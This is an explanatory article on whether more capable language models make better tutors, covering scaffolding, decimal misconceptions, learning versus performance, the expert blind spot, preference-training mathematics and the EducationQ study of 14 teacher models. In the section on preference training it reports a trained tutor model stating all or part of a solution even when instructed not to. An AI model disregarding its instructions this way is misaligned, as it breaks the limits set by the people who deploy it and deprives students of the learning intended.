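# Why more capable language models are not always better tutors: giving answers versus guiding with questions

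## What a good tutor does and how a chatbot differs

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches a student through conversation. Such programs are older than chatbots. According to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), an early one called AutoTutor worked well, but its builders had to write all its subject knowledge and feedback rules by hand. Most newer tutors run on a large language model, a system like the one behind ChatGPT that replies to text with text. A developer can turn one into a fluent tutor with a single set of written instructions. Products such as Khanmigo, from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students.

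Language models answer questions on school subjects very well, but it is much less clear whether students learn most from the models that do best on exams. Psychologists were studying what good tutors do decades before language models existed, and most of the current research uses their ideas.

### Scaffolding and the assistance dilemma

The best known of these ideas is scaffolding, which is temporary support, such as a hint or a smaller sub-question, that lets a student do what they could not yet do alone. The term comes from *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976), a study of one tutor helping young children with a construction task. The paper lists six things a tutor does: get the child interested, simplify the task, keep the child on it, point out the features that matter, manage frustration and demonstrate. As the education writer Hendrick points out in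 *We Need to Talk About Scaffolding*, half of that list concerns motivation, and people tend to forget that half.

Teachers usually connect scaffolding with the zone of proximal development, an idea from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. The zone is the gap between the problems a learner can solve alone and those the learner can solve with guidance from an adult or a more capable classmate. Later writers joined the two ideas, mostly after a book of Vygotsky's work appeared in English in 1978. In the combined approach, a tutor chooses a task inside the zone, helps the student through it, and withdraws the help as the student improves.

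It is hard for a tutor to know how much help to give and when to stop. A student who gets too little help may stall, while one who gets too much can finish the problem without doing the thinking that would have taught them something. Researchers who build tutoring software call this the assistance dilemma and consider it an open problem. One way to give too much help is answer-giving, which means supplying the solution or a step that the student could have worked out. Even a hint can give away more than the student needed, which is called over-scaffolding.

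Following a fixed rule does not seem to be enough to make someone a good tutor. In 1978 David Wood and two colleagues tested the rule of giving more help after a child fails and less after the child succeeds. They reported an enormous benefit over three less responsive ways of teaching, but they tested only 32 children, eight for each method. *What it takes to tutor* (Smit, de Kleijn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 285 three-year-olds. Its tutors followed the rule about as faithfully as the original ones had (68.9% of the time, against 70%), but the children they taught did no better when later working alone than children who had seen a demonstration, heard spoken instructions or had a mixture of the two.

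This null result comes from three-year-olds doing a block puzzle, so it is weak evidence about maths tutoring, such as teaching decimals to eleven-year-olds. Smit also told Utrecht University, for *Different conclusions after replication of famous education research*, that the study does not show that scaffolding fails, and that timing and dose matter more than people had assumed. Still, the replication removes the best-known experimental support for a mechanical rule of the kind a software developer would like to have. Wood had come to doubt the rule too. Hendrick relates that, some 25 years after the original experiment, Wood suggested that nobody, himself included, could say in advance how long to let a particular learner struggle.

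### A worked example with decimals

Suppose a student says that 0.35 is larger than 0.4 because 35 is larger than 4. This is a misconception, a consistent wrong rule that produces predictable errors, rather than a slip. The University of Melbourne's *Summary of Misconceptions about Decimal Numbers* reports that about 40% of Year 5 students think longer decimals are larger. The university's *Prevalence and Persistence of Misconceptions* gives 46%, and both pages report that the share falls to about 5% by Year 10.

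One possible reply gives the correct answer and a reason: 0.4 is larger because it is the same as 0.40, and 40 is more than 35. This is true, and the student can use the method on the next problem. But the student would still be comparing the digits as whole numbers, as they were already doing. The University of Melbourne researchers met many well-taught children who followed the add-a-zero rule correctly but, when asked to talk about it, turned out to have a wide range of misconceptions. Some children forget the rule fairly soon.

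A tutor could instead set ten more comparisons, but whether they help depends on the pairs chosen. Given 0.35 and 0.41, the student reasons that 41 is more than 35 and correctly picks 0.41. Ten pairs like that will produce ten correct answers without correcting the student's wrong rule. Given 0.5 and 0.25, the same student picks 0.25, which reveals the error.

Ordinary schoolwork can easily contain too few pairs like the last one. *Travelling the Road to Expertise* (Stacey, 2005) describes teaching programmes that use one-place decimals in the early years and two-place decimals later, and secondary textbooks that very often round everything to two places. Caitlin, a Year 5 student described in the University of Melbourne's *Whole Number thinking*, expects 4.9 to be followed by 4.10. She would not learn that this is wrong in a classroom that mostly discusses decimals of equal length.

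Mixing the lengths is not quite enough either, because different wrong rules fail on different pairs. The table below applies three of the rules Stacey describes to four pairs, each with the larger number first.

| Pair | Reads the digits after the point as a whole number | Does the same, but knows that a zero after the point makes a number small | Thinks any number of tenths beats any number of hundredths, and so on |
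|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 and 0.35 | right | right | right |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4.7 and 4.08 | wrong | right | right |
| 5.736 and 5.62 | right | right | wrong |

To find out what lies behind a student's answer, a tutor might ask, "Which is larger, 4.7 or 4.08, and how do you know?" A student who picks 4.08 because 8 is more than 7 is probably reading the digits as a whole number. A student who picks 4.7 could be thinking in at least two ways. Some students have only learned that a zero right after the decimal point makes a decimal small. Others connect decimals with fractions but put too many digits in one column, reading 0.35 as 35 tenths and 0.08 as 8 hundredths. Both groups answer correctly, and the tutor can tell them apart only by how they answer "how do you know?" Diagnosis means using a student's answers to work out the misconception or gap behind an error.

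A diagnostic question takes up a turn and may teach nothing by itself. The tutor still has to act on the answer, perhaps by having the student shade four tenths and then 35 hundredths of the same square. Stacey agrees with the common view that a busy teacher can use only a rough diagnosis, and argues that a computer should do the finer kind. Around 2003, her team had already built games in which software worked out a child's likely misconception from the child's moves and chose the next item to match. The games covered one narrow topic and did not use a language model.

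These errors are worth a tutor's attention because they last. Stacey's study followed 3,204 Melbourne students in Grades 4 to 10 and tested them up to seven times. Around 40% of the students who consistently thought longer decimals were larger, or consistently thought shorter ones were, showed the same pattern at the next test, eight months later on average. About one in six still did so after more than two and a half years. Students who guessed or mixed several ideas were more likely to become expert by the next test than students who always chose the longer decimal. Stacey's explanation is that a wrong rule produces a reasonable number of right answers, and people put the remaining errors down to carelessness.

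### Doing well in practice and learning

The student with ten correct answers looks successful, but psychologists would say the student has performed well without learning. Performance is what a student can do during the lesson or just after it. Learning is a relatively permanent change, seen in long-term retention and in transfer, which is success on problems that differ from the ones practised. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviewed decades of experiments and found that each can occur without the other. Under some conditions, the practice with the most errors even produces the most learning.

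A teacher who judges maths practice by how smoothly it goes can choose the worse method. In *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, Rohrer and Taylor (2007) taught students several types of problem and then gave them practice either sorted by type or shuffled. The students with sorted problems scored substantially higher during practice, as Glessmer (2015) notes in a blog post, but the shuffled group did far better a week later. In a later classroom experiment, students scored 72% on the kinds of problem they had practised in mixed order and 38% on the kinds they had practised in blocks, according to The Learning Scientists' *Interleaving* (2021).

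The same mistake may be even easier to make with AI, since a chatbot can raise a student's performance by doing the work. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) criticises a review of 69 studies on this ground. The review set out to measure how ChatGPT and similar tools affect student learning, and found a gain in academic performance of 0.7 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores spread around the average). That would be a large effect for anything in education. But *The Wrong Test* (2026) found that only nine of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate clearly barred students from using ChatGPT during the test. Nine allowed it and 33 did not report either way, so some of the gain may reflect how well ChatGPT does on tests.

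Chatbots can still help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools, and then all took a test without AI. Students who had been given access to AI scored higher immediately and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Both groups had the same kind of tool, so how they used it seems to have mattered a good deal.

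### How developers make a chatbot

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the developer runs huge quantities of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next word or piece of a word. Predicting the next line of an algebra textbook is hard without some grasp of algebra, so the model gains a lot of knowledge and skill in this stage. However, it is still a system for continuing text, and it is poor at holding a conversation.

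Developers then train the model on examples of good replies. Next, in preference training, people or other AI models compare replies to the same message and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of reply that raters prefer. Developers also train recent models extensively on maths and programming problems where a computer can check the final answer.

Training a chatbot on raters' preferences might produce a mediocre tutor. When a rater compares replies to a student who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.4, a clear, complete explanation looks helpful right away. A question back to the student can look evasive, and any benefit comes later, when the rater won't see it. *TutorMoments* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, reports that a helpful assistant tends to do the hard part for the student, while a good maths tutor will often ask what the student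 already knows about the problem. Adak and colleagues similarly say that training for correctness usually leads a model to give the student the full answer.

A chatbot's behaviour depends on its instructions as well as its training. Before a conversation starts, the developer of a product normally gives the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that the student usually does not see. It might tell the model to ask one question at a time and never state the final answer. The same model can therefore give answers in one product and guide students with questions in another, so it is risky to judge the model from a study of one product. Banning answers entirely is also a problem, because a student with no idea where to begin may need to be told something.

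### Size, capability and teaching quality

A model's size, its general capability and its skill as a tutor are different things, though people often treat them as the same. Size is the number of parameters, which many companies don't publish. General capability is how well a model does on tests of knowledge, reasoning and problem solving. Larger models tend to be more capable when a developer trains them in much the same way, as happens within a single model family. Across families and years, size is a weaker guide to capability, and a small recent model can easily outperform a large old one.

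The most direct measure of teaching quality is the learning gain, a student's score after teaching minus the score before it, preferably on a test taken without help and some time later. Learning gains are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers often grade the tutor's replies instead, or have a second language model play the student. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies, of which 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way and 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task.

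There are decent reasons to expect a more capable model to teach better. A tutor has to get the maths right, and working out what a child was thinking from one odd answer is itself a reasoning problem. But any current chatbot can tell 0.35 from 0.4, so extra skill at comparing decimals would not help this student, who needs the tutor to notice the rule behind the mistake and then hold back long enough for the student to find out what is wrong with it.

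## Why knowing a subject and teaching it can come apart

An AI tutor that can pick the larger of two decimals may still fail to teach a student who can't, for at least three possible reasons. It may have learned little about the mistakes students usually make. Its training may have rewarded it for finishing students' work. Or it may be bad at working out what this particular student is thinking. Only some of these are reasons to expect a larger model to teach worse.

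### Knowing how students go wrong

In the 1980s the education researcher Lee Shulman complained that researchers studying teaching had neglected the subject being taught. But he did not want to return to testing teachers on facts alone, writing in *Those Who Understand* (1986) that "mere content knowledge is likely to be as useless pedagogically as content-free skill." He coined the term "pedagogical content knowledge" for the part of a subject that matters for teaching it, including good examples and analogies for each topic and the misconceptions that students of different ages bring to it. A biology graduate who had never taught might well fail the exam Shulman imagined, which would ask teachers how preadolescents are most likely to misunderstand photosynthesis.

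Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert later ran something close to that exam with middle-school science teachers in the United States, which they describe in *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article published by the AFT, a teachers' union. They gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 students, and asked the teachers to guess the students' most common wrong answer to each. Twelve questions had one very popular wrong answer. For example, when asked what happens to the wax of a candle that burns down, 17% of students correctly chose invisible gases, while 59% thought all the wax had melted and dripped to the bottom. The teachers answered 82.5% of these twelve questions correctly but identified the popular wrong answer for only 42.7%.

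On questions with a popular wrong answer, students made moderate gains over the year if their teacher knew both the science and the common mistake, but low gains if the teacher knew only the science. Subject knowledge was enough for the other questions. Sadler and Sonnert did not assign teachers to classes at random, and better teachers may know more about both the science and the mistakes. General teaching talent is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because a teacher's grasp of electrical circuits had little to do with how well the same teacher taught chemical reactions.

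*Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress* (Baumert, Kunter and colleagues, 2010) reports a year-long study of a representative sample of German Grade 10 classes. The researchers could measure teachers' knowledge of maths separately from their knowledge of how to teach it, and knowing how to teach it had a substantial positive effect on students' learning gains. The paper's review of earlier research includes a teacher, Ms. Daniels, who understood the division of fractions reasonably well but could not show her class a correct picture of it.

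The same review also gives evidence that subject knowledge matters. Teachers with a weak grasp of the maths struggled to explain it, and teaching skill did not make up for that. Secondary students tended to learn more from teachers who had taken more university maths courses, although a 1994 study by Monk found that each extra course added less. If models are like teachers, subject skill should help up to a point and then stop helping.

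### The expert blind spot

A stronger claim is that expertise makes teaching harder. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, argue that experts in a subject tend to misjudge what beginners find hard. Experts do many steps automatically and remember little of doing them, so they can overlook steps that beginners have to work through one at a time. Hellmann and Nückles, in *Expert Blind Spot in Pre-Service and In-Service Mathematics Teachers*, write that experts also use their own knowledge as an anchor when they estimate what other people can do.

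The best-known evidence comes from algebra. Students who had taken a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of problems written as equations, such as 3x + 5 = 20, but more than half of those written in words. Nathan and Koedinger asked 105 teachers to rank six kinds of problem by how hard students would find them. The rankings of 30 middle-school teachers had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the students' results, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the 39 high-school teachers, who had generally studied more maths, the correlation was 0. They expected equations to be easiest because equations were "pure math", with no words to translate.

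High-school and middle-school teachers differ in other ways, including which students they meet. In *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, Nathan and Petrosino (2003) partly dealt with this by studying 48 trainee teachers. Whichever training programme they were on, those with more advanced maths were more likely to think students must master equations before they can solve word problems. But teachers may have learned this mistake partly from textbooks. In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) found that the wrong predictions closely matched the order of topics implied by common textbooks.

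Subject expertise does not seem to make poor teaching inevitable, either. Nathan and colleagues also discuss a study of six English teachers, all strong in literature, of whom three had trained as teachers. When choosing readings for an imaginary class of 14-year-olds, the untrained teachers took 72% from the literary canon, and the trained ones took 22%. The sample is small, but the teachers made very different choices despite having similar subject knowledge.

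### Testing models for a blind spot

If a language model has a blind spot, it would need a different cause from a human expert's, because the model has no memory of being a beginner and can write out every step when asked. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) suggest in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* that the cause is the training text, which contains many polished solutions and few records of people being confused.

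Researchers used recordings of ten university students who talked aloud while solving chemistry problems, 630 remarks in all. At each point they prompted GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to continue as a novice would. Where one student had said only "Two atoms", the model produced a tidy derivation of the whole problem. The researchers also had it estimate the chance that the student would get the next step right. Students succeeded on about 36% of steps, but GPT-4.1's average estimate was 69%. With more context, including the problem and the tutor's feedback, the average estimate rose to 83%.

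This looks very like an expert blind spot, except that it was worse in a weaker and much smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, which gave average estimates of 82% and 91%. When asked for a yes or no instead of a probability, GPT-4.1 predicted success on 42% of steps without the extra context, which is nearly right on average, while the smaller model predicted it on 88%. Neither model was very good at identifying which steps would go wrong. The two models come from different developers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size, but it does not support the idea that greater knowledge worsens a model's blind spot.

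In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge the difficulty of questions from four sources, including a US medical licensing exam and the SAT, and compared the judgments with difficulty measured on real test-takers. The models ranked the questions poorly and tended to overestimate students. GPT-5 answered the most questions correctly, 95% on average, but its difficulty rankings had an average correlation of only 0.34 with the real ones, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1.

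Li and colleagues conclude that making models larger does not reliably help. Their results are more favourable to size if one compares models within a family:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 (mini) | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 (mini) | 0.44 |
| Llama 2 | 0.04 (7 billion parameters) | 0.10 (13 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.24 (7 billion) | 0.35 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 0.26 (8 billion) | 0.31 (32 billion) |

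The larger model did better in all five pairs. Even GPT-5's poor results were uneven. It had the best correlation of all 21 models on the medical exam and one of the worst on SAT maths. GPT-5, released in 2025, was the newest model tested, so the pattern may not hold for current models.

The same study has better evidence that models have difficulty answering as if they knew less. When Li and colleagues told each model to answer as a weak student would, its accuracy usually changed by less than one percentage point. A teacher can pretend not to know an answer, but these models mostly kept answering correctly. However, the instructions were brief and contained no examples of real students' errors.

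### What preference training rewards

A tutoring model could identify where a student is confused and still solve the problem for them, if its training rewarded that. In preference training, the reward comes from raters' comparisons of replies. Meta collected over a million of these comparisons for its Llama 2 models (2023) and used them to train a reward model, which scores replies by how much raters would probably like them.

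Developers often connect scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The odds that a rater prefers A over B are therefore exp(r(A) − r(B)), so the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot to earn high scores, while charging it for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. A standard version of the quantity to maximise is

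average reward − β × KL

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the replies the new model gives. The number β is the price of drifting. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(new probability of y / old probability of y) must be the same for every reply y, which gives

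new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when one compares two replies, so training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

A fairly mild preference among raters can become a nearly fixed habit in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that raters choose a full solution over a hint 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then multiplies the model's odds of giving the solution by 4 at β = 1, by 16 at β = 0.5, and by about a million at β = 0.1. A model that used to solve the problem one time in five, and give a hint otherwise, would now solve it half the time at β = 1, four times in five at β = 0.5, and almost always at β = 0.1.

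Real training only approximates this result, because the reward model makes mistakes and the developer stops training before reaching the exact maximum. The calculation does not depend on the number of parameters. If raters chose the hint 80% of the time, the same training would push the model towards hints just as strongly.

So a lot depends on what raters prefer, and the evidence is indirect. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that annotators who see only one reply prefer a complete answer, even a presumptuous one, to a clarifying question. They did not measure annotators' choices. Instead, they had simulated users respond to each clarifying question, and marked the question as preferred only if it led to better final answers than replying directly. Models trained this way scored 4–5% higher on a set of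 factual questions, many of them ambiguous, than models trained on ordinary preferences.

That result fits their suspicion, but looking one turn ahead would still miss most of the purpose of a tutor's question. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical guide, adds that longer answers can look more helpful to annotators, and a worked solution is usually longer than a hint.

*MathTutorBench* (2025), a set of tests for maths tutors, reports that general-purpose reward models picked the better of two tutoring replies only slightly more often than chance. This is harder to reconcile with a strong preference for answers, which should have led the models to pick the worse reply most of the time. Ordinary preferences seem instead to have little to do with teaching quality, though the replies in such pairs can differ in many ways besides whether they give the answer.

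Raters' instructions probably matter too. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o and human experts replied to students' mistakes. The paper defined a useful reply as one that guided students to correct themselves instead of directly giving them the answer, so raters who applied that definition would tend to give a full solution a lower score.

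Researchers can also train reward models on tutoring preferences. The one in *MathTutorBench* reached an accuracy of 0.8 after this training. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.74 on human preferences for a reward model with only half a billion parameters, which beat larger existing reward models. The right training examples therefore seem to matter more than model size for recognising a good tutoring reply.

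*From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025) provides the most direct support for the mechanism. It trained a tutor with 7 billion parameters and varied the penalty for poor teaching. With a larger penalty, the tutor leaked fewer solutions, but its simulated student also succeeded somewhat less often. With a low penalty, the tutor often stated all or part of the solution, even when instructed not to. The tutor's size stayed the same, so the difference must come from the reward. Rewarding learning instead of approval is not a complete fix, since *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) finds that such a reward can favour telling over teaching, depending on how the developer measures learning.

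### Working out what a learner knows

Perhaps models hand over answers because they cannot mentalize, or reason about what is in someone else's mind, when they teach. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, using a puzzle they had earlier given to people.

The puzzle is a network of numbered circles, each worth some points. A learner starts at the top and moves down along the connections, collecting points on the way. The learner knows only some of the connections and takes the best route they allow. The teacher sees the whole network and the route the learner took, and may reveal one connection.

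In an example from the instructions, the learner goes through circles 0, 1, 5 and 8 and earns 4 points. Circle 8 is worth 1 point, but circle 5 also connects to circle 7, which is worth 3. A learner who knew about that connection would have used it, so the teacher can infer that this learner did not know. If the teacher reveals it, the score rises to 6. Revealing the connection from circle 5 to circle 9 would not raise the score, because circle 9 is worth no points.

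An ideal teacher, which the researchers call Bayes-optimal, makes this kind of inference for every possible state of the learner's knowledge. The value of revealing a connection x is

U(x) = Σ P(K given the route) × [V(K with x added) − V(K)]

The sum runs over every set of connections K that the learner might know, and V(K) is the score of the best route available to someone who knows K. A lazier teacher could ignore the learner and reveal whichever connection joins the circles with the most points. In the example, that teacher would also reveal the connection from 5 to 7. Telling the two strategies apart requires testing the teacher on many networks, including some where ignoring the learner leads to bad advice.

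Harootonian and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 40 puzzles, typically running each model 30 to 40 times. Most scored close to the ideal teacher, and the Bayes-optimal formula predicted most models' choices better than any of the simpler rules. People split into a better group that seemed to reason about the learner and a worse group that relied on shortcuts. Most models resembled the better group. This is fairly strong evidence that language models can take a learner's knowledge into account.

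In a second experiment, some models did a series of practice puzzles in which, before teaching, they had to mark three connections that the learner probably did not know. This step had helped people, who still taught better after it was removed. The models marked sensible connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve. Some got worse, especially after a different version of the step in which they marked the connections with the most points. The step was a short task set by the researchers, so the result does not show that longer reasoning is useless to a tutor. Many models were also already close to ideal and had little room to improve.

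The researchers warn that a good fit to the formula doesn't prove a model is reasoning about minds, since a well-learned shortcut could produce the same choices. Teaching in the puzzle is also easier than teaching in a classroom, because the puzzle's learner lacks some facts but reasons perfectly with the rest, and the teacher's instructions say so. A student who thinks 0.35 is larger than 0.4 is reasoning from a wrong rule.

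### Learning a wrong rule

In *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied wrong rules by teaching them to models. They wrote software that generates linear equations and solves them step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 known algebra mistakes. One mistake is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that 5(2x + 3) becomes 10x + 3. They first trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, until each solved at least 90% of the equations correctly.

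The researchers then trained models on a single mistake, as if to create a student with only that misconception. The models learned it but also began to fail on equations where it should not apply. A real student who mishandles brackets can still solve 2x = 6. The researchers had to mix in correct solutions to get that behaviour, and one correct example for every four wrong ones could be enough.

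Training on ten mistakes at once went better. The models learned to reproduce all ten when asked, and their accuracy at solving equations rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues think that seeing several kinds of error helped the models tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. But the models needed hundreds of examples of each mistake. With 80 of each, they met the researchers' 90% standard on only one of the ten.

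When the training examples contained only final answers, the models reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, however many examples they saw. A wrong final answer doesn't show which step went wrong, just as a student's choice of 4.7 over 4.08 doesn't show the reasoning behind it. School tests usually record only the final answer, so the data developers can get most easily is the kind that didn't work here.

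The study suggests that, given the right examples, a model can know misconceptions without harming its knowledge of correct maths. It does not show that these models could spot a mistake in a real student's work or help the student past it, because reproducing an error on request is a different skill.

### What each explanation predicts about larger models

Only the expert blind spot directly predicts that larger models will teach worse, because each gain in subject skill should take a model further from a beginner's view. The difficulty rankings mostly go against this prediction. GPT-5's poor result on SAT maths fits it, but the five comparisons within model families do not.

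If models tutor poorly because they lack pedagogical content knowledge, extra subject skill should stop helping, but it should not make their tutoring worse. A larger model could even tutor better if it also learned more about students' errors. If the problem is weak reasoning about learners, larger models should also tutor better, provided that this reasoning improves with general capability. Liu and colleagues' experiments cannot settle the matter because none of their models was large.

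If the habit of giving answers comes from preference training, a model's size should make no difference as long as the raters' preferences and β stay the same. Size would do harm only if something else changed with it. For instance, raters might choose a larger model's solutions over hints more often because those solutions are more often correct. If raters chose solutions 90% of the time instead of 80%, the multiplier at β = 1 would rise from 4 to 9. This is speculation about raters, but researchers could test it by comparing small and large models from one family just before and just after preference training. A blind spot caused by expertise should already be present before that training, while a habit learned from raters should appear only afterwards.

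## Experiments with simulated students

Comparing tutor models is easier when they all teach the same student. A person would remember the lesson from one tutor to the next, so researchers often use a simulated student, a language model prompted or trained to act as a learner. It costs little and can start from the same point with every tutor, but it may not respond to teaching the way a person would.

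### Fourteen teachers and one student

In *EducationQ*, Shi, Liang and Xu (2025) had 14 language models teach Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. The 1,498 questions came from two standard tests of general capability. GPQA Diamond supplied 198 very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The other 1,300 covered 13 subjects at ten levels of difficulty and came from MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten answer options.

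The student first answered a question and wrote out its reasoning. The teacher then saw the question, the student's reasoning and answer, and whether the answer was right, but not the answer options. In each of five rounds, the teacher asked a question, adding feedback or a correction if needed, and the student replied. Finally, the student was shown its original reasoning and the whole conversation, and answered the original question again.

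The main measure was the student's learning gain in percentage points, which the paper calls the absolute learning gain. Teaching can also talk a student out of a right answer, so the researchers calculated a second measure:

positive–negative impact ratio = right answers spoiled / wrong answers repaired

A ratio of 0 would mean that the teacher never turned a right answer into a wrong one, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it did so as often as it corrected a wrong answer.

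The student answered 93 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly before teaching and 118 after lessons from the best teacher, a gain of 25 questions, or 12.63 percentage points. For every wrong answer that became right, 0.26 right answers became wrong. Combined with the net gain of 25, this ratio implies that about 34 wrong answers became right and about 9 right answers became wrong.

The table gives the results for all 14 teachers. Before teaching, the student's accuracy over all the questions was 47.73%.

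| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Gain on GPQA Diamond (points) | Gain on MMLU-Pro (points) | Overall gain (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 12.63 | 10.77 | 11.01 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | not listed | 7.58 | 7.46 | 7.48 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 8.08 | 5.85 | 6.14 | 0.28 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | not listed | 9.60 | 5.27 | 5.84 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72 | 8.08 | 5.00 | 5.41 | 0.33 |
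| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 5.05 | 4.85 | 4.87 | 0.40 |
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 4.55 | 4.08 | 4.14 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Nemo | 12 | 4.55 | 3.85 | 3.94 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | not listed | 5.56 | 3.54 | 3.81 | 0.30 |
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 | 3.54 | 3.69 | 3.67 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | not listed | 3.54 | 3.23 | 3.27 | 0.46 |
| Command R | not listed | 2.53 | 3.00 | 2.94 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not listed | 3.54 | 2.27 | 2.44 | 0.40 |
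| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 | 2.02 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.69 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's size nor its score on general tests predicts how well it teaches. Their evidence on size is fairly good. Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly twice the gain of the 405-billion-parameter version, which only narrowly beat the 8-billion-parameter one. Still, size and overall gain were positively correlated among the eight teachers with a listed size. The rank correlation works out to about 0.43, which is uncertain with so few models.

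Nous Research made Hermes 3 by further training Llama 3.1 70B, so it has the same size and pretraining as the best teacher. Its student gained 4.14 points, while the best teacher's student gained 11.01. The gap almost certainly comes from what the two developers did after pretraining, which fits the idea that a model's teaching habits depend heavily on that stage.

The evidence on general capability is much thinner, because the paper reports the teachers' own GPQA Diamond scores for only three of them. Those scores come from a check in which the three models also took the role of student:

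| Teacher | Its own score | Gain with Llama 3.1 70B as student | Gain with Qwen 2.5 72B as student | Gain with Mistral Nemo as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.97% | 12.63 | 8.59 | 7.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 45.45% | 8.08 | 4.55 | 2.53 |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.35% | 4.55 | 2.53 | 0.00 |

The three models rank in the same order as teachers and as test-takers, whichever model they teach. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result doesn't support the claim that capability is a poor predictor of teaching ability.

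The check also addresses the suspicion that Llama 3.1 70B won in the main result because it was teaching a copy of itself. Its lead over Qwen was 4.55 points with the Llama student, 4.04 with the Qwen student and 4.54 with the Nemo student, so the match between teacher and student seems to have mattered little. The other two models didn't do especially well at teaching themselves either. However, the check included only 3 of the 14 teachers and used only the GPQA Diamond questions.

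The size of the lead depends a good deal on the questions. The researchers ran three teachers twice on the full set of 448 GPQA questions, partly to see whether the results were stable. The two runs agreed closely, but Llama 3.1 70B now led the 405B model by only five or six questions. The full set includes GPQA Diamond. Assuming the Diamond questions went the same way each time, the 70B model seems to have gained about six of the other 250 questions, and the 405B model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about ten each.

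Llama 3.1 70B, the overall winner, did best in health, where its student gained 24 points, and in philosophy and psychology. In maths its student gained only 2 points, and nine teachers did better. The best maths teacher was o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, with a gain of 9 points, followed by Llama 3.1 405B with 8. On these results, Llama 3.1 70B would not be the best choice for a maths tutor, though each of these subjects had just 100 questions. All 14 models date from 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

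### What the leading teachers did

To find out why some teachers did better, Shi and colleagues collected 148 conversations in which only one teacher had repaired the student's answer. They paired each with a conversation that had not helped, and had GPT-4o grade both. The best predictor of an improvement was good questioning for Llama 3.1 70B and good feedback for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The exact strength of these links is doubtful, since the analysis implies that one extra point for feedback multiplied Gemini's odds of success by over 5,000. A regression on few conversations can easily produce such a figure.

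The difference is clearer in a question about legal procedure. A patent holder wants a jury trial, and the correct answer is that the lawyer should demand one in the complaint, the document that opens the case. The student thought the lawyer should file the demand within 14 days of serving the complaint. Gemini asked whether waiting was wise and what advantages an earlier demand might have. The student then suggested putting the demand in the complaint, and Gemini used later questions to test that idea against new circumstances.

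Llama 3.1 8B tutored the same student on the same question. It asked about the pros and cons of juries, then counterclaims, appeals, inconsistent verdicts and settlements. These are reasonable questions about patent trials, but the model never returned to when the lawyer must make the demand, and the student repeated its original answer. GPT-4o nevertheless gave this conversation 8 out of 10 for achieving the learning objective.

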